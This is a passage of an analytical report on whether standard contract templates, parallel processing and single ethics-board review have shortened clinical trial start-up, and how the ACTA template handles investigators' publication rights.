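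Lawrence and colleagues report median contract negotiation times of 41, 46, 46, 64, 109 and 151 days for six trials that used this template. Requests to change the wording did not generally cause the delays. The 64-day trial was the first to use the new version. In the 109-day trial, several hospitals had concerns about the version of the drug that a company was supplying. The slowest trial had a study plan from a sponsor outside the United States, and the hospitals needed an extra attachment on European data protection law. A template can do little about problems like the last two, because they are specific to the study.

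Whether these six trials were fast depends on the comparison. Four had medians below the 91 days that contracts took to reach full execution in the 2010 study, but none was as low as the 39-day median for agreeing on terms. The trial times cover only contracting, not budget or ethics review, so the 39 days may well be the fairer benchmark. But the 2010 contracts were of a different kind, and the data include no comparison group of similar federal trials without the template.

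The results look better in four COVID-19 trials that used this template or a similar one. Hospitals took an average of 16 days to fully execute the contract in the fastest trial and 75 days in the slowest. Lawrence and colleagues compare these times with the 103-day average from 2010 and report savings of 27 to 87 days. They acknowledge that some of the difference arose because hospitals prioritized COVID-19 research and put other studies on hold.

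The paper's abstract reports savings of 48 days for the ACTA and 57 days for the federal template but doesn't explain how either figure was calculated. The 48 is consistent with an average of the savings in the two surveys, 40 and 55 days, which is 47.5 unweighted and 48.6 when weighted by each survey's number of uses. The 57 is exactly halfway between 27 and 87, the smallest and largest savings in the COVID-19 trials. If the 57 was calculated this way, it is based on two emergency trials and a ten-year-old baseline, and leaves out the six other trials.

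The age of the baseline matters because contracts could have become faster for other reasons. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* examined nine large heart-disease trials and found that the median time to execute a contract fell from 167 days in trials from 2004 to 2007 to 119 days in trials from 2008 to 2012. This 48-day drop equals the headline saving for the ACTA, but it happened before the ACTA existed. The trend may not have continued at that rate, but a comparison between the 2020s and 2010 can't show that a template caused the whole difference.

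These estimates would also be more convincing if an outside group had obtained similar ones. Libby Salberg, who directed Vanderbilt's contracts office, helped write both the 2010 study and the 2023 evaluation, and Vanderbilt coordinated the initiative that produced the ACTA. However, the researchers were open about the limits of their data, and the people who run a programme are often the only ones with access to its records.

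### Voluntary and mandatory templates in Europe

Several European governments and industries have introduced national standard contracts, and some made them mandatory. A mandatory contract reduces selection bias, because easy and difficult negotiations have to use the same text. The main comparison is in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Startup Times*, by Hänel, Madelung and Rohde, which draws on more than 15,000 contracts negotiated since 2005 by IQVIA, a contractor that runs trials for drug companies.

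| Country | Template | Contract times afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mandatory from 2014, with a standard method for costs | Median fell by more than 40% within a year |
| Ireland | National contract and budgeting approach from 2022 | Median fell, but IQVIA had few contracts |
| Italy | Mandatory minimum from 2019, without a standard method for costs | Median fell by about 16%, which was not statistically significant, then reached a record high in 2023 |
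| Belgium | Optional from 2019 | No significant overall fall, although contracts on the template were faster at IQVIA's main sites |
| Denmark | Optional from November 2021 | No fall in 2022 |

France had the clearest improvement, but when it imposed the contract it also introduced a costing template and had one coordinating hospital negotiate each study's budget on behalf of the others. Italy imposed a contract without standard costs and got a small improvement that did not last. This suggests that the budget reform accounted for much of France's improvement, although comparing two countries five years apart is not a controlled experiment, and the pandemic soon disrupted Italy's figures. Hänel and colleagues describe the typical effect as short-term.

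Belgian data help in interpreting the American surveys. IQVIA estimates that 80 to 90% of Belgian contracts used the optional template by 2024. At the firm's most important Belgian sites, contracts on the template were significantly faster than the rest, as in the ACTA surveys. If the template had caused all of that difference, the overall time should have fallen as more people adopted it, but it did not fall significantly. The pandemic may have hidden a real improvement, but another likely reason is that the quick, uncontroversial contracts moved to the template first.

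IQVIA has an interest in the question, since it negotiates contracts for its clients and recommends that Germany make its own standard clauses compulsory. But it also reported the disappointing results from Italy, Belgium and Denmark, which makes the French figure easier to believe.

A voluntary template can fail even when hospitals like it, as in Germany. Hospitals, universities and drug companies jointly wrote model clauses, and most of the 14 German sites that IQVIA surveyed were willing to use them with at most minor changes. But the company usually sends the first draft, and many leave the clauses out because their global headquarters requires its own wording. The German government has therefore planned to make standard clauses binding unless both sides agree otherwise for a particular study.

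Making a standard contract mandatory did not stop negotiation in the United Kingdom. The country's model agreement dates from 2003 and is effectively compulsory for National Health Service hospitals. *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues, 2025) measured contract times in REMAP-CAP, a large pneumonia trial that a Dutch university hospital ran across Europe. Before the pandemic, 15 British hospitals took a median of 196 days to complete their contracts because hospitals still negotiated changes to the standard text. The other countries took 224 days, which was only slightly longer. *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial* reported a similar figure of 194 days, and the contract with each hospital was the slowest single step in that trial.

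During the pandemic, the British government gave REMAP-CAP priority and adopted a firm policy against adapting or negotiating contracts. The median time across 132 hospitals fell to 5 days. In the other European countries in the trial, where hospitals kept negotiating, it fell only from 224 to 183 days, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

This is the best evidence that a standard contract can save months, because the other countries faced the same pandemic and took part in the same trial. It supports the rule against changes more than the template, because British hospitals already had the template when they were taking 196 days. The trial's priority status must have helped too, since the support of the country's Chief Medical Officer gave hospital managers a strong reason to sign quickly. A ban on negotiation would probably save less time in an ordinary year, when hospitals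 could respond by declining the trial.

Britain has since tried to extend standardization to ordinary commercial trials. After a review by Lord O'Shaughnessy in 2023, the government recommitted to a mandatory national approach to contracts and costs. An interactive tool now calculates the cost of a trial, so each hospital has less to negotiate. Hänel and colleagues say the tool shortens negotiations but do not say by how much. They could not estimate the effect of the British template because it was introduced too long ago.

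### Doing several things at once

A hospital can also save time by working on the contract, the budget and the ethics application at the same time. In the 2010 study, centres spent 33 days working on the contract alone and 48 days on the ethics review alone. If both figures applied to a typical trial, starting the two together could save up to 33 days, as much as a master agreement saved on the terms. It would also let the trial start earlier, which a faster contract often does not.

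Martinez, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Activating clinical trials*, examined how these tasks interact at the University of South Florida. Contract negotiations there took 55 days on average and budget negotiations 46, and the two ran in parallel. In a trial with these times, cutting contract negotiations to 22 days would save only nine days, because budget negotiations would still take 46. The saving would be larger in a trial where the contract took much longer than the budget.

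The researchers simulated the university's office on a computer to test possible improvements. In the simulation, doubling the capacity to handle both contracts and budgets cut the average start-up time by 28%, from 82 to 59 days. Adding capacity for only one of them did not help. These predictions come from a model of one office, but they fit the French and Italian experience fairly well.

The simulation also suggests that templates could speed up trials that do not use them, a benefit the surveys would miss. When the number of new trials rose from 14 to 16 a month, the average start-up time increased by 11% because work piled up in the queue. A template that freed a lawyer from a few long negotiations could therefore shorten the wait for other trials in the same office.

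Mayo Clinic reorganised its whole process along these lines. CenterWatch's *Mayo's Startup Acceleration Project Cuts Timelines Dramatically* reports that start-up time fell from 183 days in 2015 to an average of 65 in 2019. The clinic began handling financial, contractual and regulatory work at the same time, hired five associate project managers to coordinate it, and used a dashboard that showed overdue tasks in red. Lawrence and colleagues note that Mayo also used the ACTA, but that giving each trial a trained project manager reduced delays the most.

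The 118-day drop is much larger than any reduction from the ACTA, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison at one wealthy institution. The measurement may also leave out part of the wait. Mayo Clinic now aims for 65 days or less, but it starts counting only after it has finished assessing the study, and some committees have to give their approval before then.

Ethics review and contract negotiation cannot run entirely in parallel. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* points out that a consent form must tell patients what costs they might have to pay, and the hospital and the company settle those costs in their negotiations. The ethics board can review the rest of the form in the meantime, but it cannot approve the final version until the two sides agree on who pays.

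In a larger study, *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*, Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of coordination from that of a well-ordered process. They compared 13 trials that together opened 308 sites between 2019 and 2024, all of which tracked their progress electronically. Six trials also used a standard sequence of parallel tasks, each with a deadline, and a "site navigator" who met every hospital's team weekly. Their sites opened in a median of 133 days. The median was 191 days in the three trials that had the sequence but no navigators, and 277 days in the four that had navigators but let each hospital set its own pace.

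The trials were not randomly assigned to these groups. The leaders of the slowest trials had rejected the standard sequence, and the fastest group included two COVID-19 trials. Still, the order of the results suggests that a navigator cannot do much without a timetable to enforce. Even with both a navigator and a timetable, only 31% of sites met the 90-day goal.

Hospitals in the fastest group were not significantly more likely than the others to meet the contract deadline. The clearest differences were in how soon hospitals submitted their ethics paperwork and finished training their staff, and better contract wording would not have sped up either step.

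## Did a single ethics review shorten approval?

A single ethics board usually reaches its decision faster than many separate boards do. Whether hospitals can then start their studies sooner is less clear, because they still make their own checks and have to learn another institution's procedures. When researchers timed these steps separately from the board's review, the steps took much longer.

### Why one study went to dozens of boards

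When each hospital's own IRB reviewed the same study plan, the reviews could differ widely. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a survey of 68 hospitals that all considered the same plan. Approval took from one day to 303 days. The boards also disagreed about how much review the plan needed. Some exempted the study, most chose an expedited review, and 17% required a review by the full board. The expedited reviews actually took longer than the full ones.

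But sites sometimes lose more time before and after board review than during it. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed a study at 14 sites, which took 45 days on average to send their boards the paperwork. The boards approved the study in 14 days, and the sites needed another 30 days to start. Instant approval would have saved about 14 of the 89 days.

Participant safety was also an argument for reform. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial by Jerry Menikoff, who warned that repeated review spreads responsibility across many boards and could expose participants to undue risk. A board that knows forty others are reading the same plan may assume that one of them will catch a problem.

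Some research networks used a single ethics board voluntarily before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the practice compulsory. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large treatment trials in 2001, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026). The NIH announced a draft policy in December 2014 and issued the final version in June 2016, which took effect on 25 January 2018 after a postponement. The policy covers most NIH-funded studies in which several US sites follow the same plan. A similar requirement took effect in January 2020 under the Common Rule, the regulation that protects participants in most federally funded research.

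In *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022) see the repeated postponements of both mandates as a sign of how much universities had to change. They add that the agencies issued no central guidance on how institutions should adapt their procedures and computer systems.

### One agreement for more than a thousand institutions

If the lead university's board reviewed a study for all 50 sites, it would need 49 reliance agreements, each negotiated separately with another site. The NIH funded a common agreement, SMART IRB, to avoid this. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agreement's drafters consulted 115 institutions, including universities, community hospitals and independent review boards, before launching it in July 2016.

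An institution joins SMART IRB by signing a short document that binds it to the same terms as every other member. Any member can then review a study for any other member without further legal negotiation. SMART IRB is like a master agreement with a very large number of parties instead of two. Members decide study by study whether to use it.

The agreement leaves a few points open for each study, such as which institution makes decisions about medical privacy and which one reports serious problems to federal agencies. It also supplies defaults for these points, so institutions without strong views don't need to discuss them.

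SMART IRB sets conditions for joining, because a hospital that gives up its own review needs a reason to trust the board that replaces it. A member must have a formal commitment to the federal government to protect research participants and must name a contact person. If it has its own board, it must also have assessed the quality of its protections within the past five years. This last condition may discourage some institutions. When StrokeNet, an NIH-funded network for stroke trials, asked 371 sites to renew their agreements, 43 were unwilling or unable to join SMART IRB. Linke and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the assessment requirement.

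Most institutions did not object to a single ethics review. SMART IRB had more than 580 members in 2019 and more than 1,080 by March 2023, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023). By January 2026 it had over 1,300.

Hospitals now accept the terms for a particular study quickly. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs IREx, an NIH-funded website where boards and hospitals record their reliance arrangements. Serdoz and colleagues report that hospitals typically accepted the terms within two days of gaining access to a study on the site. Nearly half of more than 2,300 acceptances took a day or less. The reform would have been a clear success if negotiating reliance agreements had been the main obstacle.

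### What a hospital still has to do

A relying hospital gives up the ethics decision but remains responsible for the research on its premises. SMART IRB divides the work roughly as follows.

| Task | Reviewing board | Relying hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | Approves it, demands changes or refuses | Checks that its staff and facilities can carry it out |
| Consent form | Approves the final text for every site | Fills in local details, such as who pays for treating injuries |
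| Local law and medical practice | Takes them into account | Tells the board about them |
| Conflicts of interest | May add stricter safeguards | Investigates its own researchers and proposes safeguards |
| Problems during the study | Judges how serious they are and may suspend the study | Reports them and deals with the staff responsible |

The hospital may also need approval from its own committees, such as those for radiation safety, biosafety or pharmacy. These committees existed before the reform, and a single IRB does not replace them.

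Much of this work is necessary. A board in another state may not know the local age of consent, or that a treatment it considers routine is unusual at a particular hospital. Green and colleagues warn that a board with incomplete local information could approve research that breaks state law. But the hospital's researchers, who used to fill in one application, now often fill in two, one for the distant board and one for their own institution.

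### Faster approval, but weak comparisons

*Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* tested SMART IRB within a trial of two flu vaccines for preventing heart and lung complications. The 13 sites that relied on the single board received approval after 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the one comparison site. Because there was only one comparison site, much of the 40-day difference could have come from a single slow hospital. The relying sites were 22 days faster than a published average of 103 days for academic medical centres.

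The advantage was also smaller by the time patients entered the trial. Relying sites enrolled their first patient after 126 days and the comparison site after 149, a difference of 23 days. The 13 sites had agreed to try the new arrangement, so they may have been better prepared than most, and they reported their own times. Costs were higher than the estimates for local review, though those estimates had no established baseline. Only 47% of the people involved said they were satisfied or very satisfied, and many said changing their institution's culture was a challenge.

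The nine heart-disease trials whose contracts sped up before the ACTA existed provide a much larger comparison. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021) analysed these trials, which Duke University's research institute coordinated, in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*. Sites took a median of 255 days from receiving the final plan to enrolling their first participant. Regulatory approval, which includes ethics approval and the paperwork for shipping the drug, took a median of 78 days at sites that used a central board and 165 days at sites that used their own. The central-board sites enrolled their first participant after 199 days and the others after 287.

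The sites with central boards were therefore 87 days ahead at approval and 88 days ahead at first enrolment. This is surprising, because a quick ethics review helps only if the contract is also ready. About half of the sites signed their contracts first and then waited a median of 30 days for regulatory approval. Most of the others already had approval and were waiting for the contract, so a faster board could not have helped them. The wait for approval was probably longer than 30 days at sites with their own boards. Even so, the choice of board alone seems unlikely to have saved 88 days, and the sites with central boards were probably faster at other tasks too.

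The type of institution may explain part of the difference. A large university hospital usually has its own board and many other committees, while a private clinic may have neither. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) found that sites affiliated with major research universities took 103 days longer than other sites to get approval from the same single board. That gap is larger than the one between central and local boards in the Duke trials.

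Some evidence still suggests that central boards saved time in those trials. The share of sites using one rose from about a fifth in the trials that began between 2004 and 2007 to about three-fifths in those that began between 2008 and 2012, while the median start-up time across all sites fell from 267 to 237 days. If sites that were already fast had simply switched to central boards, the overall time would have stayed the same, as it roughly did when Belgian hospitals adopted their optional contract template. But contracts also became faster, so central boards may account for only part of the 30-day drop.

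*Outcomes of shared institutional review board* compared approval times in a trial of treatment for high blood pressure during pregnancy. The median was 41 days at the seven sites that shared a board and 56 days at the 38 sites with their own boards. With only seven sites in one group, a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

### The board's decision was the quick part

The Reproductive Medicine Network, a group of NIH-funded fertility researchers, had better data for comparing the two systems because the same six main sites had taken part in trials under both. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* compared two of the network's past trials with three current ones that used a single board. The average time for board review and initial approval fell from 66.7 to 24.0 days, but the average time for the whole process rose to 111.2 days by one of the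 study's figures and 123.3 by the other.

The board's review took up only about a fifth of the total time. Every institution still required local approval of some part of the study, most often the wording of the consent form, and the requirements varied considerably. The hospitals also checked conflicts of interest and changes of staff. Five trials are a small sample, and the newer ones may have been more complicated. But the comparison used the same sites, so the result can't be explained by slow hospitals happening to choose the single board.

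IREx's records show a similar pattern across many more studies. The board took a median of 33 days to approve the lead site and 12 days to approve each relying site's application. Between the two reviews, the relying sites had to receive the approved documents, prepare their local paperwork and obtain their institution's clearance, which took a median of 108 days in 2020.

Serdoz and colleagues could time only some of the work within those 108 days. Hospitals' research-protection offices took a median of 17 days to record their local reviews, and the lead study team took 16 days to prepare each site's application. Medians do not add exactly, but these two tasks probably account for less than a third of the wait. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining time passed while study teams at the relying sites worked out their own institution's procedures and filled in its forms.

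Those teams became faster with practice. The Trial Innovation Network, which supports NIH-funded trials, used single boards for more than 70 studies. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022) report in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* that the median time between inviting a hospital to rely on the board and receiving its application fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. The boards still took about two weeks to approve each application. The improvement therefore came from hospitals preparing their applications faster, after the network had standardised its process and trained people to use it.

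Local additions can cause long delays in Europe too. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* examined an observational study of brain injuries at 66 centres in 18 countries. Most of the countries first reviewed the study centrally, but 55% then required further approval. Obtaining every required approval took a median of 114 days, and the extra reviews could extend the process to 535 days.

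### Two studies in which the new system was slow

White, Proulx and colleagues (2021) report in *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* that a trial of mentoring for early-career scientists from underrepresented groups had to postpone its start by two months because single-board approval took longer than expected. The University of Pittsburgh's board took a median of 94 days to add each of 26 institutions to the study, and the slowest quarter took at least 220 days.

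Some institutions accepted Pittsburgh's review quickly, while others first did their own detailed review. One required a further change after it had handed the review over to Pittsburgh, which delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. Returned forms often contained errors and needed new signatures. Pittsburgh eventually reduced these errors by sending out forms with the standard answers already filled in, which it could have done from the start.

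The COVID-19 pandemic added to the delay, since ethics offices gave priority to research on the virus and some staff at home could not sign or scan documents. Only 9 of the 21 institutions that had begun the process before the pandemic had finished by March 2020, so the pandemic does not explain the whole delay. Pittsburgh also did not use IREx or SMART IRB's online system. The two-month delay is measured against the organisers' plan, so it does not show that 26 separate reviews would have been faster. White and colleagues think they would probably have taken longer.

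Lamers-Johnson and colleagues studied a project without federal funding, whose sites could choose how to arrange approval. Its 85 sites made 72 submissions to the single board. In 46% of these, the institution used the SMART IRB agreement, and in 40% it also carried out a local review. Approval took longest at sites that used SMART IRB.

This result may partly reflect which institutions join SMART IRB. Research universities are likely to belong, and they were slow in this study. Approval times also differed greatly by region. Midwestern institutions completed their local step 129 days faster than Southern ones, a gap that the wording of a reliance agreement is unlikely to explain. The result does show that institutions can sign a common agreement and still be slow.

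### High first cost, cheap repetition

Some of these disappointing results come from studies in which the institutions were using a single board for the first time. Setting up reliance takes a lot of work, because lawyers have to read the agreement, the hospital has to decide which checks to keep, and its staff have to learn the other board's forms. Little of this has to be repeated if the same institutions work together on another study.

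University researchers in CARET, a large cancer-prevention trial, ran many smaller studies within the main trial. Their ethics boards made cooperative agreements to avoid reviewing each one separately. The average approval time for each substudy fell from more than six months to one month, according to *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial*.

Suppose a hospital's own board takes 60 days to approve a study, while relying on another board takes 100 days the first time and 30 days each time after that. The hospital loses 40 days on its first study and is still 10 days behind after the second, but by the third its total approval time is 160 days instead of 180. A researcher who measured only the first study would conclude that the reform had failed, while one who measured only the tenth would find that it had cut approval time in half.

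Many hospitals may not get far beyond their first study. By 2022, the average relying site on IREx had used it for 5.4 studies, but the median site had used it for only two, and one had used it for 55. The average is higher than the median because a few large institutions did much of the repeated work. Hospitals may also have relied on boards outside IREx, in which case these figures understate their total experience.

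Researchers' opinions also improve with experience. *Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs* surveyed people who had worked on NIH-funded studies, and more than 84% agreed that multi-site trials benefit from a single board. Among those who had used one for more than ten studies, 56% described the process of joining positively, compared with 42% of those who had used one for fewer. The more experienced group may also work at institutions with more support staff, so experience is probably not the only reason.

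StrokeNet signed its agreements before most of its trials existed. In 2014 its first 161 performance sites took a median of 27 days to sign a reliance agreement that would cover the network's future studies. Some of the network's agreements were due to expire in July 2023, and sites took more than 100 days on average to approve new ones. Linke and colleagues explain that nobody was in a hurry because the network had sent the new agreements long before the old ones expired. Many of the network's contacts were also out of date. No old agreement ran out before its replacement was ready, so the delay seems not to have held up any studies.

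Experienced staff can save a lot of time even without a single board. The study that reported CARET's results was a trial at 48 veterans' health facilities. The median time for a facility to approve it fell from 255 days in the first phase of recruitment to 94 in the second. Its organisers gave most of the credit to an ethics specialist who had joined the coordinating centre. The 161-day reduction is larger than the savings in the flu-vaccine and Duke comparisons, although the organisers had also gained experience during the first phase.

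When everyone involved knows the procedures and treats a study as urgent, approval can be very quick. During the pandemic, the NIH's own board reviewed a COVID-19 study for research centres at the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Alabama at Birmingham. *Leveraging CTSA hubs for rapid, large-scale, high-impact research* reports that the study started within a few days of submission. This case involved only two outside institutions and a public emergency, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary trial at fifty hospitals would be approved.

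### Why the savings disappeared

In March 2022, SMART IRB's leaders invited 63 people from research institutions, government agencies and independent boards to discuss why single review was still difficult. Green and colleagues reported the participants' views. Most participants ran or oversaw ethics review, and the workshop did not measure how much delay each problem caused, but their explanations are consistent with the delays in IREx's records.

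Their most direct explanation was that hospitals kept reviewing studies they had handed over to the single board. Most relying institutions required an internal submission, with review ranging from a short administrative check to the equivalent of a full ethics review. Some rechecked all the legal criteria for approval after the single board had already done so.

Many hospitals kept the internal form because they used their ethics office's computer system to send studies to the pharmacy, the radiation-safety committee and other reviewers. Without an application in that system, those reviewers might never learn that the study existed. Hospitals could have used a shorter form, but somebody would have had to redesign the system and persuade each committee to accept the change.

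The boards also had different procedures, forms and deadlines for reporting problems. A hospital's researchers previously had to learn only their own board's rules, but if the hospital relies on ten outside boards, they may have to learn ten sets. The common agreement settled the institutions' legal relationship but left most of their daily routines unchanged. SMART IRB has a committee that recommends common procedures, but institutions have been reluctant to adopt them.

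Much of the administrative work moved from ethics offices to researchers. The lead study team now often passes questions and documents between the board and every site, and many teams lack both the training and the money to do this. Some lead researchers did not know they needed a single board, or assumed their own institution's board would serve, and found out otherwise just before the study was due to start. Workshop participants thought the NIH had made this worse by no longer requiring a plan for single review in the original grant application.

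The confusion can also put participants at risk. Serdoz and colleagues had heard of researchers who started a study once their own hospital had recorded its local information, not realizing that they still needed the single board's approval. These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to know how often this happens.

Workshop participants also thought the rules allowed too few exceptions. Most institutions could approve a simple, low-risk study in less than two weeks, so coordinating several of them under one board could easily take more effort than it saved. A single board may also be unsuitable when one site gives patients a drug and another only analyses their scans, or when emergency research requires consultation with each local community. The NIH policy and the Common Rule made this harder because they covered different studies and allowed different exceptions.

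The participants recommended specialist staff to coordinate reviews, a shared computer system and more flexible rules. StrokeNet has since let sites verify most of their own staff, and its board now reviews only the lead investigators and anyone with a conflict of interest to disclose. In a sample of ten sites in one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the board had approved concerned local staff. The network has also sent hospitals a memo asking them not to repeat the full ethics review. Linke and colleagues still listed unnecessary duplicate reviews as a problem in 2026.

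### The unfinished rule for company-funded trials

The NIH policy and the Common Rule apply mainly to federally funded research. A drug company can already use a central board, but hospitals in a company-funded trial may still insist on separate reviews. In September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, proposed to change this. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) would require American institutions in most FDA-regulated multi-site studies to rely on one board.

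The FDA had expected to issue the final rule in January 2026, according to *Demystifying FDA Processes*, an article by WCG, a company that sells ethics reviews. It missed that date. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published a plan to speed up early clinical trials. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) says only that the FDA is "considering rulemaking" on a single board, although the FDA had published a proposal nearly four years earlier. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats the plan as a continuation of the 2022 proposal and notes that most of the plan is not binding.

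A final rule may not come soon. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) says formal rulemaking can take more than a year. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that agencies often miss the dates on their agendas, sometimes by years. In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026) still listed single boards as an item on the government's 2026 regulatory agenda.

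The plan also proposes to expand SMART IRB, which seems likely to help mainly if institutions adopt common procedures as well as the common agreement. If the FDA makes single review compulsory, hospitals and companies will have to settle how to choose the board and divide the remaining duties, much the same questions that hospitals faced under the NIH policy. Some drug studies could also fall under three sets of requirements, because the FDA's proposed rule has a different scope from the NIH policy and the Common Rule.

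HHS estimates that ethics approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add as much as 13 months before an American trial enrols its first patient, but it does not say how much of this comes from ethics review. It also says that some boards don't read the study plan until the FDA has finished its 30-day review of an application to test a new drug in humans. Using a single board would not remove this delay, which can hold up a trial even at one hospital. The department wants to encourage boards to start earlier through a pilot programme.

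## Did independence survive standardization in clinical research?

Nobody knows, because the researchers who studied standard contracts and single ethics review mostly measured time. Independence here means that investigators, the doctors who run a trial at a hospital, can publish results the sponsor dislikes, and that an ethics board can refuse a study or demand changes, whoever pays for the review. The ACTA's terms protect the freedom to publish fairly well, but their effect on what hospitals published is unknown. There is even less evidence on ethics boards, because federal agencies have never assessed how well the boards protect people who take part in research.

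### The ACTA's publication clause

Publication was one of the eight most troublesome terms in drafting the *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement* (ACTA, 2014). Under the agreement, a hospital may publish the data and results from its work on the trial, but it must send the sponsor its draft at least 30 days before submitting it anywhere. The hospital must consider the sponsor's comments in good faith but can reject all of them.

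If the draft describes an invention, the sponsor can also make the hospital wait up to 60 days while the sponsor applies for a patent. The review and the patent delay together can last at most 90 days. The sponsor can also ask the hospital to delete confidential information, but only where this does not prevent "the complete and accurate presentation and interpretation of the Study results". The trial's own data and results do not count as confidential for publishing purposes, so a sponsor cannot have a bad result removed by calling it confidential.

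Suppose a draft reports that 12 of 200 patients suffered liver damage and mentions an unpublished detail of how the sponsor makes the drug. The sponsor could remove the manufacturing detail but not the finding about liver damage. If the detail helped to explain the damage, the hospital could argue for keeping it, although the publication section names nobody to settle the dispute. The hospital is still much better off than an evaluator under OpenAI's 2025 services contract, who could not publish until OpenAI approved the text in writing.

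A separate rule for multi-centre trials can delay publication far longer, and it will usually apply because the ACTA is designed for trials at many hospitals. Each hospital agrees that the first publication will be a joint one covering every site. It may publish its own results once the joint paper has appeared, once the sponsor confirms in writing that there will be none, or if nobody has submitted one within 18 months of the trial ending at all sites. If no joint paper appears in that time, the hospital can also ask for the combined data.

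There is a good scientific reason for this rule. Robert Califf, senior author on a Duke University survey of trial contracts that predates the ACTA, argued in a Duke Health statement that publishing one site's share of a multi-centre trial is not sound practice, because one site almost never has enough patients for a statistically significant result. A hospital that treated 20 of 2,000 patients could easily conclude, by chance, that a good drug doesn't work. But the rule can also help a sponsor that wants to delay bad news. The 18 months begin only when the last site has finished. On a literal reading, a joint paper submitted in month 17 also keeps every hospital waiting, even if journals keep rejecting it.

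A revision in November 2025 changed about twenty of the ACTA's clauses, mostly on matters such as insurance and liability. WCG's *ACTA Template Updates* (2026) lists only one publication change, which affects when a hospital can request the combined data. The hospital must wait 18 months after the study is complete, and completion now includes the final database lock, after which nobody may alter the data. If the last site closes at the end of March and the database is locked at the end of June, the hospital waits three months longer. Waiting until staff have finished correcting the data makes sense, but a slow lock would now delay access for every site.

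### What sponsors obtained in separate negotiations

Researchers have mostly studied sponsors' control by reading the study plans that ethics committees approve, which often set out who may publish. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995, and found similar constraints on publication rights in another 44 from 2004. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covered 647 plans for trials with industry involvement, of which 456 mentioned a publication agreement. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents of 42 Danish trials. The last column of the table applies each study's criteria to the ACTA.

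| Study | Trials | Sponsor's control | Would a trial under the ACTA count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 in Denmark, 1994–95 | Owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 22; other constraints in 18 | Yes, because the sponsor owns the data |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | Could block or at least review publications in 393 (86%) | Yes, because the sponsor reviews drafts |
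| *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* | 42 in Denmark, 2012–13 | Some constraint in 30 (71%); investigators had to follow the sponsor's comments in 31% | Yes for the 71%, no for the 31% |

The headline figures combine different powers. The 86% includes both sponsors that can only read a draft for 30 days and sponsors that can suppress it. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to separate these cases, but the wording in the study plans was often too ambiguous. The share of sponsors with a veto could therefore be far below 86%. A survey that used the same categories today would show no improvement even if every sponsor had given up its veto and adopted the ACTA.

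According to Kasenda and colleagues, the earlier Danish study showed that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. In almost a third of the 2012–13 trials, sponsors could require investigators to comply with their comments. The ACTA allows sponsors to do neither, so it gives investigators more freedom than they had in a substantial minority of those trials, perhaps as many as half. But most of the trials took place in Europe, and American universities may have been getting better terms.

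In the United States, the Duke survey found that most contracts gave a hospital access to the data from its own site but rarely to the full data from all sites. The ACTA's promise of the combined data after 18 months is an improvement, though 18 months is a long wait.

Readers of medical journals seldom learned about these restrictions. Among 268 published trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could read, 197 articles did not mention the agreement. In another 25 articles, the investigators suggested that they had been free to publish, but the study plans for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. None of the consent documents given to patients in the 30 restricted Danish trials mentioned the restrictions. The researchers who discovered this had to sign confidentiality agreements before they could see the documents. A public template helps because anyone who knows that a trial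 used the ACTA unchanged can look up the terms.

It is harder to say whether restrictive terms led to less publication. In a rough comparison using counts from Kasenda and colleagues' study, 240 of the 393 trials in which the sponsor could block or review publications appeared as full journal articles (61%), compared with 28 of the 39 trials without constraints (72%). Chance could easily produce a gap of this size with only 39 trials in one group, and academic investigators sponsored most of those 39. Overall, trials sponsored by companies and by investigators had the same publication rate, 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but a sponsor could mislead doctors about one drug by blocking only a few papers.

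### A higher floor, where sponsors accept it

The ACTA's written terms improved the minimum protection for investigators by ruling out a veto on publication. They were slightly worse for a university that could otherwise have published without any review, because it now has to wait at least 30 days. Few universities would have lost much, since only 14 of the 417 company-sponsored plans with publication terms in Kasenda and colleagues' study left investigators free of constraints.

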